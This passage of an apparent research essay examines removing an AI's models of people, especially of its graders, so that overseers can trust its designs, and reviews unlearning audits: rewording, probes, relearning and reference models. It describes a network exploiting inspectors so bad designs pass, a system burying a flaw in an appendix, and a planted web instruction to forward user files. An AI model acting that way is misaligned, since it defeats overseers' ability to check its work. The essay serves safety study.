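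Nobody appears to have published a search of this kind for evaluator models, which matter more for the audit argument. A developer could score weights by their importance on answers that a grader overrates, then exclude those that also matter for judging whether an answer is correct. The lesson from Wu and colleagues is that the two sets of examples should be as alike as possible. The developer could, for instance, ask two questions about the same answers: what the grader would say and what is true. The developer should also choose the size of the cut on one grader's verdicts and test it on another's. Otherwise the search could easily find weights that the network needs for reading long answers, and cutting those would make it worse at predicting graders only because it reads worse.

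## Measuring the damage to language and other abilities

An edit aimed at a network's model of people can also damage its ability to read, as the parameter cuts did. A more precise method might avoid that. But if using language depends on modelling people, even a perfect edit would damage the network's language ability, and a developer needs to know by how much.

### Why predicting text involves its author

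Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that networks trained only to predict text sometimes form partial representations of what its author believes, wants and intends, and that these representations affect what the networks write next. The reason is that the next word often depends on who is writing. If $a$ is a possible author, then

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{text so far}) = \sum_a p(a \mid \text{text so far})\; p(\text{next} \mid a, \text{text so far}).$$

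A network that predicts well has to do something equivalent to this sum, which includes guessing the author.

Andreas illustrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe the propositions on list A, a third believe those on list B, and a third believe both lists, even where they conflict. Each article consists of ten propositions by one unnamed author. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles and had it generate new ones. Of these, 31% fitted an author who believes list A, 33% fitted one who believes list B, and the rest fitted only an author who believes both. A linear probe identified the type of author from the network's activations with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's internal state to its average for list-A articles, 89% of what it generated came from list A.

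Suppose, for illustration, that each list has 50 propositions, the lists don't overlap, and authors choose at random with repeats allowed. A network that cannot infer the author must treat all 100 propositions as equally likely, so its loss is 6.64 bits per proposition. That is only about 8% higher than the 6.13 bits averaged by the best possible predictor, which infers the author as the article goes on. But if the network wrote articles of ten propositions, only about one in 500 would keep to one list, compared with two-thirds of the encyclopedia's articles.

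Ordinary language depends on knowledge of people in more varied ways. Linguists study these under *pragmatics*, the part of meaning that comes from context. In "Maria phoned Jo because she needed advice", "she" refers to Maria, since people who need advice call others to get it. "It's freezing in here" may be a request to close the window. Irony depends on what the speaker believes, and a good explanation leaves out what the reader already knows.

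The author-modelling argument has a strong form, that no network can use language competently without a model of people, and a weak form, that removing the model always impairs some ability. The encyclopedia example supports the weak form, but only for a fairly simple kind of model. The network had to sort articles into types, which it could do without understanding that a belief can be false. Andreas cautions that the representations found in real networks are narrow and useful for specific tasks, and are not general models of belief or desire.

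Developers also rely on author models to control networks. Andreas describes an experiment in which networks answered questions about common misconceptions. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were true. That share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. A network that could no longer imitate a particular kind of author might also stop responding to an instruction to be careful.

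### How far language and theory of mind come apart

If the strong form were true, every fluent network should be able to track beliefs. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight networks from five families on 192 short passages. In each passage, one character puts an object in one place and another moves it while the first is either present or absent. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". They compared the probabilities each network gave to the two places.

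Only 14 of the 41 networks responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best network reached 74.5%, while 613 people who each completed one passage averaged 82.7%. The other 27 networks almost certainly include some that write fluent English, so fluency doesn't seem to require reliable belief tracking. But accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. That fits the weak form, since larger networks also predict text better, but many other abilities improve with size too. The sample excluded the strongest commercial models.

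Both people and networks were also more likely to name the object's old location after "John thinks" than after "John looks", whether or not John had seen the move. The effect in people was close to the middle of the range for networks. Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" often introduces uncertain or false claims, which a network could learn from word patterns alone. A network could therefore lose the ability to track what John saw and still get some false-belief questions right because of the word "thinks". Tests after an edit should use both wordings.

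Experiments that disable parts of a network give more direct evidence about separability. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six networks with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four groups: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem had two versions that differed in one detail, such as whether Ali won or lost a competition, and the researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the change in the answer. They took the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most on one task, replaced those neurons' values with the values from the other version of the problem, and measured accuracy on all the other tasks.

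| Neurons disabled | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the group | Fall on tasks outside the group |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | Under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

These results suggest that a developer could damage social reasoning without much harm to grammar, arithmetic or code. But the within-group effect was smallest for social reasoning. The social reasoning tasks range from naming emotions to judging whether behaviour is appropriate, and they may share too few components for any single ablation to disable them all.

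The language tasks in this experiment covered only grammar and word meaning. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested pragmatics and found a much closer connection with theory of mind. Across 48 networks, average accuracy on theory-of-mind tests correlated with average accuracy on pragmatics tests at 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than general language scores did. Their cuts harmed both theory of mind and pragmatics, but the difference between the effects on pragmatics and on general language was too uncertain to establish that the cuts had spared general language.

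The two sets of results are compatible if "language" means something different in each. A network can probably keep its grammar after losing theory of mind, but it is unlikely to keep its understanding of irony and indirect requests. The strong form of the claim is therefore false for fluent writing, while the weak form is probably true for conversation. The evidence is weaker for evaluator models, because none of these experiments tested whether a network can lose its knowledge of graders and keep everything else.

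### Suppressing claims about minds

A developer might want a chatbot to stop claiming to be conscious without making it worse at understanding people. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's claims about its own mind can change without affecting its ability to understand people. The researchers compared three small safety-tuned models from Meta and Google with versions in which an edit to the activations undid much of the effect of safety training. Both versions of each model rated, from 0 to 10, how far chatbots, machines, animals and natural things have minds, and answered similar questions about themselves. The researchers then compared these answers with those of 500 people in the United States.

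Removing the effect of safety training raised the models' ratings by 2.3 points for chatbots and by 2.1 for both machines and the models themselves. Accuracy on three theory-of-mind tests changed by +2.4, −4.2 and +0.8 percentage points, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The researchers also compared the activations of Meta's Llama-3-8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning moved the direction for attributing minds to things away from the direction for safety but barely changed the relation between safety and theory of mind.

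Safety training appears able to change what a model says about its own mind without much effect on its ability to infer other people's beliefs. The evidence does not rule out a modest effect, because the 4.2-point fall had a p-value of 0.063. The experiment also reversed the effects of safety training rather than removing a learned model of people, so it does not show that theory of mind can be separated from language.

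Before the edit, the safety-tuned models attributed less mind to animals than people did, which probably wasn't a goal of safety training. After the edit, their ratings rose by 1.6 points but stayed below the human average. Almost none of the 260 harmful requests that Kim and colleagues used to construct the edit presupposed that an AI has a mind, yet the edit changed ratings of cows and cheetahs. A developer who checked only theory of mind and general knowledge would have missed this side effect.

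### Why standard scores miss the damage

Perplexity averages over every word, and few words depend on what somebody thinks. Suppose one word in 200 does, and an edit lowers the probability the model gives to the right word in those places from 0.8 to 0.2. That would be a severe loss of social understanding, but it would multiply perplexity by only $4^{1/200}$, or about 1.007. A perplexity of 7.00 would become 7.05.

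By the same calculation, a large rise suggests another kind of damage. The rise that Wu and colleagues caused in Llama-3-8B was about 28 times as large, on a logarithmic scale, as the one in this example, so most of it is unlikely to come from words that depend on theory of mind.

General benchmarks have a similar weakness, because they test a fixed set of abilities, often with multiple-choice questions. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for harmless questions that a network could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. Using RMU to remove hazardous biological knowledge from one network lowered its MMLU score only from 58.5% to 57.4% and did not change its score on a test of common misconceptions. But on harmless questions built from keywords in the forget set, 45.7% of its answers received the lowest grade, compared with none before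 unlearning. One such question was how virology relates to other sciences.

The researchers also trained another network to search for questions, on any subject, that the model answered badly. On the 75 questions they kept, 98.7% of the answers received the lowest grade. Because the search selected for failure, this result shows that severe gaps exist but not how often an ordinary user would encounter one. Adding the failed questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning fixed some gaps but created others.

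Damage also tends to be worse close to the forget set. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, made two networks unlearn 100 small sets of Wikipedia passages on ten broad topics. After gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity was 5.2 times its original value on the forgotten passages, 3.8 times on other passages about the same topic, and 2.4 times on other topics. In a follow-up test with questions about the passages, accuracy fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points respectively. NPO did far less damage, but it also removed less. Su and colleagues measure how much damage spreads with the ratio

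$$\rho = \frac{\log(\text{perplexity after} / \text{before, on other text})}{\log(\text{perplexity after} / \text{before, on the forget set})}.$$

A value of 0 means the edit did no damage on the other text, and 1 means it did as much damage there as on the forget set. The averages above give roughly 0.8 for the same topic and 0.5 for other topics.

When the target is a network's model of people, it is hard to find text unrelated to the forget set. Most sentences in a false-belief story could also appear in a novel or an email. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) found that even loose connections between the forget and retain material can reveal losses that the original benchmarks missed. In conversation, a single reply may require both a fact the network should keep and an inference it should lose, so tests that separate the two will probably underestimate the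 damage.

### Checks for each kind of human model

A developer can look for damage where the removed knowledge is most likely to matter, and use a matched control to check whether the network still understands the text.

| Human model removed | Test of an ability that might suffer | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | Dialogue: notice that two people arranging a meeting have different Tuesdays in mind | State the date that each person mentioned |
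| Theory of mind | Moral judgement: compare a nurse who knowingly gives a harmful drug with one misled by a wrong label | Say which drug each patient received |
| User model | Summarise a lease for Priya, a first-time tenant, and for her solicitor | List the terms of the lease |
| User model | Ambiguity: answer "Who won the football?" when the user hasn't said which country's football | Answer when the user names the competition |
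| Evaluator model | Explain a flaw in a design to an engineer who has overlooked it | Find the flaw when asked about that part |
| Evaluation awareness | Notice that an invoice is fake | Add up a genuine invoice |
| Knowledge of people and psychology | Advise a manager whose team is afraid to report mistakes | Summarise the company's reporting rules |

The lease example can show whether an edit succeeded or went too far. A network without a user model shouldn't infer from spelling mistakes that a reader is new to renting, but it should still adapt the summary if told so in the prompt. Readers can try to match each unlabelled summary to Priya or her solicitor. The network should respond to the football question by asking which game the user means, which is only a minor inconvenience. A confident answer about the wrong game would count as damage.

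Moral judgement needs its own test because a network can learn all the rules and still misapply them. If it cannot represent what each nurse believed, it may judge both nurses only by the harm. The developer should also include questions about animals because of what Kim and colleagues found.

Code and mathematics tests serve as controls. Han and colleagues found that disabling neurons for social reasoning had little effect outside social reasoning, so a large fall in arithmetic would suggest that the edit was imprecise. Programming tests should include vague requests as well as exact specifications. "Make the page less annoying" requires the network to guess what annoys people, and an edited network might fail at that but still sort a list correctly.

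Some of the damage comes from editing the network at all, whatever the edit removes. To estimate this part, the developer can apply the same method at the same strength to stories about outdated timetables, then subtract the resulting damage from that of the real edit. The difference is a better estimate of the damage caused by losing the model of people itself.

### Recognising manipulation

The most important losses may be to safety. Suppose a user asks an assistant to write a friendly message to his aunt, telling her that the bank needs her security code today and that she shouldn't worry her children about it. Every sentence would be polite, so to recognize the scam, the network has to work out that the aunt will believe something false, that the user wants her to, and that not telling her children keeps them from correcting her. A network that has lost its models of people is less able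 to invent such a scheme, but it might still write the message for someone who has.

A network without its models of people could still recognise familiar frauds by their wording, as a spam filter does, but this would be little help against a new scheme or one spread over several innocent-looking requests. The network would also be easier to manipulate. If an assistant reads a web page that tells it to forward the user's files, inferring who wrote the instruction and why helps it recognise the attack.

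The ability to manipulate and the ability to recognise manipulation are therefore worth testing separately. They draw on much of the same knowledge, so an edit that removes one will probably weaken the other. Training a network not to manipulate leaves it the knowledge to recognise manipulation, but this only suppresses the ability to manipulate and doesn't remove it. Another option is to keep an unedited network as a monitor that only flags suspicious requests. The edited network's designs would remain independent, but the developer would have to trust the monitor.

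A system that can't model its overseers may also fail to tell them what they need to know. Suppose a transit design saves money by closing a footbridge that the engineers assume will stay open. An honest system should mention this prominently, but to do so it has to realise that they don't know. A system that can't tell what the engineers know might mention the closure only in a list of 4,000 changes. They could then miss the problem, even though the system would not be deceiving anyone.

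This favours a narrow edit. A system needs information about what its overseers want and which facts they lack, but much less about which bad arguments they find convincing. It is uncertain whether any edit can separate these, because the same belief, that engineers rarely read appendices, could help a system put a warning on the first page or hide a flaw in the appendix.

### Comparing two edits

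A comparison needs to show how much knowledge an edit removed and how much ability it left. Let $b$ be the score before the edit, $a$ the score after it, and $g$ the score from guessing, which stands in here for a network that never had the knowledge. Then

$$\text{knowledge lost} = \frac{b-a}{b-g}, \qquad \text{ability kept} = \frac{a-g}{b-g}.$$

Suppose a developer wants to stop a transit-planning network from predicting its engineers' approval. The developer could make a broad edit that targets what the network has learned about false beliefs, persuasion and graders, or a narrow edit that targets only what it has learned about the engineers' known mistakes. The numbers in the next table are invented.

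| Test | Guessing | Before | Broad edit | Narrow edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict which of two equally sound designs the engineers prefer | 50% | 90% | 54% (90% lost) | 66% (60% lost) |
| Notice a misunderstanding in dialogue | 25% | 85% | 49% (40% kept) | 82% (95% kept) |
| Write summaries that suit the named reader | 50% | 90% | 62% (30% kept) | 84% (85% kept) |
| Distinguish accidental from deliberate harm | 50% | 90% | 70% (50% kept) | 88% (95% kept) |
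| Recognise manipulation | 50% | 90% | 66% (40% kept) | 86% (90% kept) |
| Write code to an exact specification | 0% | 60% | 57% (95% kept) | 57% (95% kept) |
| General multiple-choice exam | 25% | 70% | 69% (98% kept) | 69% (98% kept) |

The two edits score about the same on code and the general exam, although the broad one has destroyed most of the network's ability to recognise manipulation. It is better to set one minimum for knowledge removed and another for ability kept, and to reject any edit that misses either. The ratio of knowledge lost to ability lost is a poor way to choose, because an edit that did almost nothing could have an excellent ratio.

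The audit argument can help set the minimum for knowledge lost. In the earlier example, where one design in ten was good, half the bad designs passed inspection if the network modelled its inspectors and one in twenty passed if it did not. Suppose the share of bad designs that pass falls from the first figure towards the second in proportion to the knowledge lost. After the narrow edit, 23% of bad designs pass, so the probability that a passing design is good is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.23), or about 33%, compared with 18% before the edit. After the broad edit, 9.5% of bad designs pass, and the probability that a passing design is good rises to about 54%.

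The broad edit could be the better choice for a system that only turns survey data into transit plans, provided that someone else checks the data for attempts to mislead the system. It would be a bad choice for an assistant that talks to the public, which would lose more than half its ability to detect when a user is deceiving someone.

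## Testing whether the knowledge is still there

In the invented comparison, the narrow edit reduced the transit network's ability to predict its engineers by 60%. That figure came from one set of questions asked immediately after the edit. The network might do better if the questions took another form, or after a little more training. An audit for removal deliberately makes such changes, and the network passes a test only if the knowledge does not come back.

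| Test | What a fail proves | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| New wordings and languages | The edit covered only some ways of asking | Little, since another prompt may still work |
| Probes with control tasks | The activations still carry the information, whether or not the network uses it | Probes of that kind cannot read it at that layer, though the weights may still hold it |
| Brief relearning on part of the material | The weights still held the rest, if the training could not have taught it | The knowledge is gone or well hidden, if the network still works and the auditors tried hard |
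| Comparison with a reference model | The network differs from one that never learned the material | On the measures compared, the two are alike |

The tests run roughly from weakest to strongest.

### New wordings and languages

The easiest audit is to test for the same knowledge in a different way. In 2023 two Microsoft researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to forget the Harry Potter books, using text that replaced names and other details with generic content. They had GPT-4 rate how much familiarity with the books the model showed when continuing Harry Potter passages, and this *familiarity* score fell by 77%. Lynch, Guo and colleagues then ran eight tests on the fine-tuned model in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024).

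| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts in Spanish and Russian | Still less familiar than the original network, which itself did badly |
| Prompts designed to get round refusals | Familiarity rose modestly |
| Opening lines or a summary of the books in the prompt | Familiarity rose |
| Further training on about 1% or 10% of the books | With 10%, familiarity came close to the original network's |
| Trivia questions | Better than the original on short answers, and only a little worse with two options |
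| Probes | On easy questions, they read the right answer as well as in the original |
| Telling the original network to feign ignorance | Its familiarity fell, but less than unlearning had lowered it |
| Related subjects | Less familiar with English mythology and the making of the films |

The unlearning met Casper's low standard for scoping, which is to do more than an instruction could. But the trivia results suggest that the network had mostly stopped writing like a Harry Potter book while retaining information about the plots. Lynch and colleagues suspect that the familiarity score was biased in the method's favor, since a high score requires names and terms that the network was trained to avoid.

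*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that simple changes to the prompt raised accuracy on unlearned material by up to 1750%. That increase multiplies the score by 18.5, so the starting score can't have been above 5.4%. On a multiple-choice exam with four options, that would be far below the 25% expected from guessing, which again suggests suppression.

If an unlearned network answers a reworded question correctly, that is usually convincing evidence that the knowledge is still there, because rewording a question doesn't give away the answer. More elaborate prompts can give it away. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, examined an attack in which a program searches for a string of 100 tokens to put before every question. The attack had raised an unlearned network's accuracy to nearly 55% on about 1,300 four-option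 questions about hazardous biology. Recording the right option for 55% of those questions takes about 1,430 bits, and 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, so the string could in principle contain the answers.

To test this, the researchers overfitted a small network to the questions, searched for a string that worked on it, and then gave that string to the original network, before overfitting. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Some of that rise could come from knowledge the network already had but seldom showed, so the experiment doesn't establish how much knowledge the string added. But it does mean that an auditor should try a prompt on a network that never learned the material before concluding that the unlearning failed.

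Test results also depend on how the network has to answer. The same kind of attack almost restored an unlearned network's accuracy when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but barely helped when the network had to write the answer out. An audit of a transit planner should therefore examine the designs it produces as well as its answers to multiple-choice questions about engineers.

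### Probes with control tasks

A network may still represent its user's age even if its outputs never mention it, and a probe can test for this. But the probe is also trained, and with enough examples and flexibility it may learn to infer age from the words in the prompt. Its success would then reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network represents.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe relies on memorising. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, and then trained the same probes on a *control task*, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. The language model can help only by identifying the word, so the probe has to memorise the tag that goes with it. The probe's *selectivity* is its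 accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with a hidden layer of only 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the larger neural probe could learn meaningless labels almost as well as grammatical ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

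*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control is unlike any real task. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that is harder to fault, which keeps the real labels but shuffles them within groups. Its probes predicted whether copying an activation from a written chain of reasoning would recover the right answer. Because this depended partly on how early in the chain the activation came, the control shuffled labels among activations from the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

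The equivalent test for a user model is to shuffle the users' ages among conversations on the same topic. If a probe predicts the real ages much better than the shuffled ones, it is using more than the link between topic and age (homework questions, for example, mostly come from children).

Even a selective probe can estimate a user's age from how the network represents the spelling in the prompt, whether or not the network has a model of the user. This problem is worse when probing for models of people than for parts of speech. The auditor should run the same probe on a network known to lack a user model, if one exists, and count only the difference between the two results.

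A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. A non-linear probe might still find it, and a fact can be stored in the weights without reaching the activations that a probe reads on a given input. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes do poorly on networks unlearned with RMU, although a well-chosen prompt can still elicit the supposedly deleted answers. Probes are especially likely to fail on these networks because RMU scrambles activations.

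### Brief relearning

A *relearning test* retrains the network on some of the removed material and then tests it on the rest. If the edit only suppressed answers about a subject, restoring some answers should restore others. But if the edit removed the facts, learning when one war began won't bring back the year of an unrelated treaty.

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition. Take the question whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer (1948), the weights should look no different from how they would look in a world where the answer was 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The condition is

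$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells you about the other.

Nobody can check this directly, so the researchers approximate it. They collect nearly independent facts, split them at random into an accessible part and a held-out part, and make the network unlearn both. They then retrain the network on the accessible part and test it on the held-out part.

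The tests Roger summarised in his post used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from its original training: the years of major events in the twentieth century, questions from MMLU, and questions on hazardous subjects. The researchers applied three unlearning methods, which were gradient ascent with a retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They set the strength of each so that accuracy on other subjects fell by no more than 5%. In each run they then retrained the network on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. Unlearning had lowered accuracy on these held-out facts, considerably with gradient ascent and RMU. Retraining brought it back to at least 88% of what the original network scored after the same retraining. Making the unlearning much stronger didn't prevent this recovery. In one RMU experiment, the network could still recover the forgotten years even though accuracy on the retained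 subjects had fallen to 25%.

The 88% is the recovered score divided by the original score, so it includes correct guesses. On four-option questions, a network that never knew the facts would score about 25% by guessing, which is 31% of an original score of 80%. The share of real knowledge recovered is therefore somewhat lower than 88%, but the difference is far too small to change the conclusion.

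The same arithmetic changes how to read the result for the invented birthdays, which made Roger doubt tests on facts added late. The ratio for those birthdays was under 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers. A network that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so a ratio of 35% is close to complete removal if the original network still knew nearly all of them. RMU's ratio stayed high even for these birthdays.

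The researchers also tried to build a network that would beat their test. They taught birthdays to the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of them, so the facts had to remain in the weights. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared relearning with weaker tests on a larger scale. They used eight methods to produce 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to unlearn hazardous biology, then tried to recover the knowledge in 11 ways. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six, which they call *tampering*, changed the activations or weights. The next table gives accuracy on four-option questions for the original network and the best version from each of five of the unlearning methods,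 along with a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of long answers.

| Method | Untouched | Best prompt | Best tampering | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
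| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

An auditor using only prompts would have measured 28% accuracy, a few points above guessing, in a network treated with representation rerouting, but retraining could raise that to 66%. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks in 64 of the 65 networks, and at least as well as a set of private attacks from the UK's AI Security Institute in 60. No fine-tuning run took more than 16 steps, and a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

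Only tamper attack resistance held up, but the table shows that the network could barely write. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) finds the same pattern in 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The versions that had changed mainly on the target subject regained a lot (27 percentage points for RMU and 30 for its adaptive variant), while those that had changed a great deal in general regained little because they no longer worked. Resistance to relearning should count as a success only if the network also passes ordinary language tests.

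Whether a network passes also depends on how hard the auditor tried to recover the knowledge. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), relearning recovered knowledge from one network after several lighter attempts, including storing its weights at lower precision, had failed. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that the result depends heavily on the training settings, since retraining that is too weak recovers nothing and retraining that is too strong ruins the network. According to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), methods like NPO tend to resist relearning on the removed subject better, while methods like RMU better resist fine-tuning on unrelated text. If an auditor tries only one kind of retraining, the ranking of methods may therefore depend on which kind they chose.

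### When the retraining supplies the answers

Feng and colleagues found that relearning can also make unlearning look less effective than it is. They wrote multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 invented authors and trained Phi-1.5, a small model that Microsoft released before TOFU existed, on some of them. After training on 100 to 500 questions, Phi was significantly better at answering questions about the other authors, who could not have been in its original training data. The questions evidently share patterns that reveal the answers. An auditor who saw the same improvement in an unlearned network would have concluded that the knowledge was still there.

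This could explain some recoveries, but not the most striking ones. Feng and colleagues themselves cite a network whose accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 64.4% to 29.9% after RMU, then rose to 62.4% after retraining on five examples from the retain set, which are too few to teach that much biology.

Sometimes the retraining text is unrelated to the forgotten subject. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, sorted retraining texts by relevance to the forgotten material and reported that more relevant text brings back more of it. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, noticed that the texts differed in length, so the network took more training steps on some than on others. When they gave every text the same number of steps and took the best result along the way, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For the network that had unlearned Harry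 Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler brought back about as much as descriptions of Harry did.

They think that when retraining recovers forgotten knowledge, the form of the retraining sentences matters more than their subject. They made a Llama-2 network forget ten authors from the TOFU dataset, then tried to recover their full names with two retraining sets. The first asked other questions about the same ten people, such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of different people, in nearly the same words as the forgotten questions. After one stretch of gradient ascent, the first set recovered nothing, even though its questions contained the missing names. The second set brought the names back after a few steps. Nobody could guess a name like Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti from questions about a writer in Taipei, so this is good evidence that the names were still in the weights.

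If a developer unlearns false-belief stories written from one template, somebody might later fine-tune the network on harmless stories with the same sentence pattern and unintentionally revive the ability. In these experiments, rewriting the forget set in many different forms before unlearning reduced this effect and made the unlearning faster.

### Comparison with a reference model

The way to tell recovery from teaching is to give the same retraining to a reference model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network answers 80% of questions about its graders before unlearning and 30% after. An auditor retrains it on half of the material, and it answers 72% of the held-out questions. A reference model that never learned about the graders scores 35% on those questions after the same retraining. If the original network would still score 80%, the share recovered is

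$$\frac{72 - 35}{80 - 35} = 82\%.$$

Most of the knowledge was still in the network. The formula doesn't include the unlearned network's own 30% because that figure may reflect only how strongly the network was refusing.

If the reference model had instead reached 65%, the share would be (72 − 65) / (80 − 65), or 47%, even though the unlearned network behaved exactly as before. The estimate would also be more sensitive to error. An error of 3 points in the 72% would move it by 20 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the first result.

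Training networks without the material takes a lot of computation, so the fullest comparison so far uses small image classifiers. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten networks that had never seen one class of picture, to measure how much such networks differ by chance. They compared internal representations using CKA, a measure that equals 1 when two networks represent a set of images in the same way. On pictures of the missing class, the ten networks averaged 0.80 with one another, while the original network, which had been trained on the class, averaged 0.58 with them. Two unlearning methods, SSD and POUR-P, reduced recognition of the class to 0%, but the resulting networks scored only 0.60 and 0.63 against the ten, barely higher than the original.

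All seven methods tested fell outside the range of the references on this measure. As a check, the researchers ran the same audit on an eleventh retrained network, which passed five of the six measures and was inconclusive on the other. They conclude that a network outside the range has not reproduced retraining, but they allow that one inside it might still retain something the audit missed.

Being outside the range doesn't prove that knowledge remains, because two networks can both lack it and still differ internally. The relearning results are stronger evidence. The researchers repeatedly showed each network five pictures of the missing class until it recognised 90% of new ones.

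| Network | Runs that got there | Passes through the pictures | Accuracy on other classes by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

Most of the reference networks, which had never seen the class, also learned it, so relearning after 30 passes is only informative when compared with theirs. SSD and POUR-D relearned the class sooner than the reference networks and kept more of their other abilities, as they would if some knowledge remained. SCRUB also relearned quickly, but its accuracy on everything else was 0%, so it had probably just started to give every picture the same label. Amnesiac passes the test, though there were only three runs, and its representations of the missing class were less like the reference networks' than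 those of any other method that kept its accuracy.

### Why models of people are harder to test

Nearly all of these experiments concern facts about books, biology or invented authors, or classes of images. They carry over badly to models of people, because Deeb and Roger's test needs facts that can't be inferred from one another. Suppose the network has unlearned that a certain engineer skims long reports, rarely checks footnotes and likes a summary on the first page. An auditor retrains it on the first two facts and asks about the third. A correct answer wouldn't show that the third fact was still in the network, since the network could have guessed it from the fact that she skims.

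Abilities are even harder to test. Deeb and Roger say that their test doesn't cover them, and give the example of coding, which no one can divide into parts that don't help with each other. Theory of mind has the same problem. Retraining a network on half of a set of false-belief stories teaches it to handle the other half, and a reference model would learn this too. The auditor then has to measure a small gap with large errors, as in the second calculation above. The speed of relearning may be a better measure than the final score in this case, as it was for the image classifiers.

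A network can also rebuild removed knowledge from what it retains. For example, a network that retains knowledge of human psychology might use it to infer its graders' preferences. Under the definition of removal used so far, this needn't count as a failure, because a reference model with the same knowledge of psychology could do it too. But the engineers in the audit argument want to know whether the network can predict them now, regardless of how it gained that ability. For them, the comparison with a reference model is too lenient, and it matters more to test directly whether the network can predict which of two equally sound designs they would prefer.

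The network can also get information about people from the prompt. A real request for a transit design might include the engineers' comments on last year's proposal. An audit that uses only bare questions would miss what the network can learn from those comments, just as a similar test of Harry Potter knowledge misses what a few opening lines bring back. The auditor should run each test with and without such material. If the network can predict the engineers only when the prompt includes their comments, further unlearning is unlikely to help, and the developer would do better to remove the comments.

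### An examiner who already knows people

In 2021, Christiano considered whether hiding information about humans from an AI could keep it from predicting them. In his proposal, an adversary would try to extract facts about people from the AI's intermediate results, acting in effect as a very thorough probe. Training would change the AI until the adversary failed.

The contest works only if the adversary doesn't already know the facts, because otherwise its right answers aren't evidence about the AI. For an ordinary secret, this is easy to arrange by drawing a random number that the adversary never sees. But measuring knowledge of what people are like in the same way would mean running the whole training process in many worlds with different kinds of people. This is the same problem as with the treaty and the World Health Organization, except that here nobody has an approximation.

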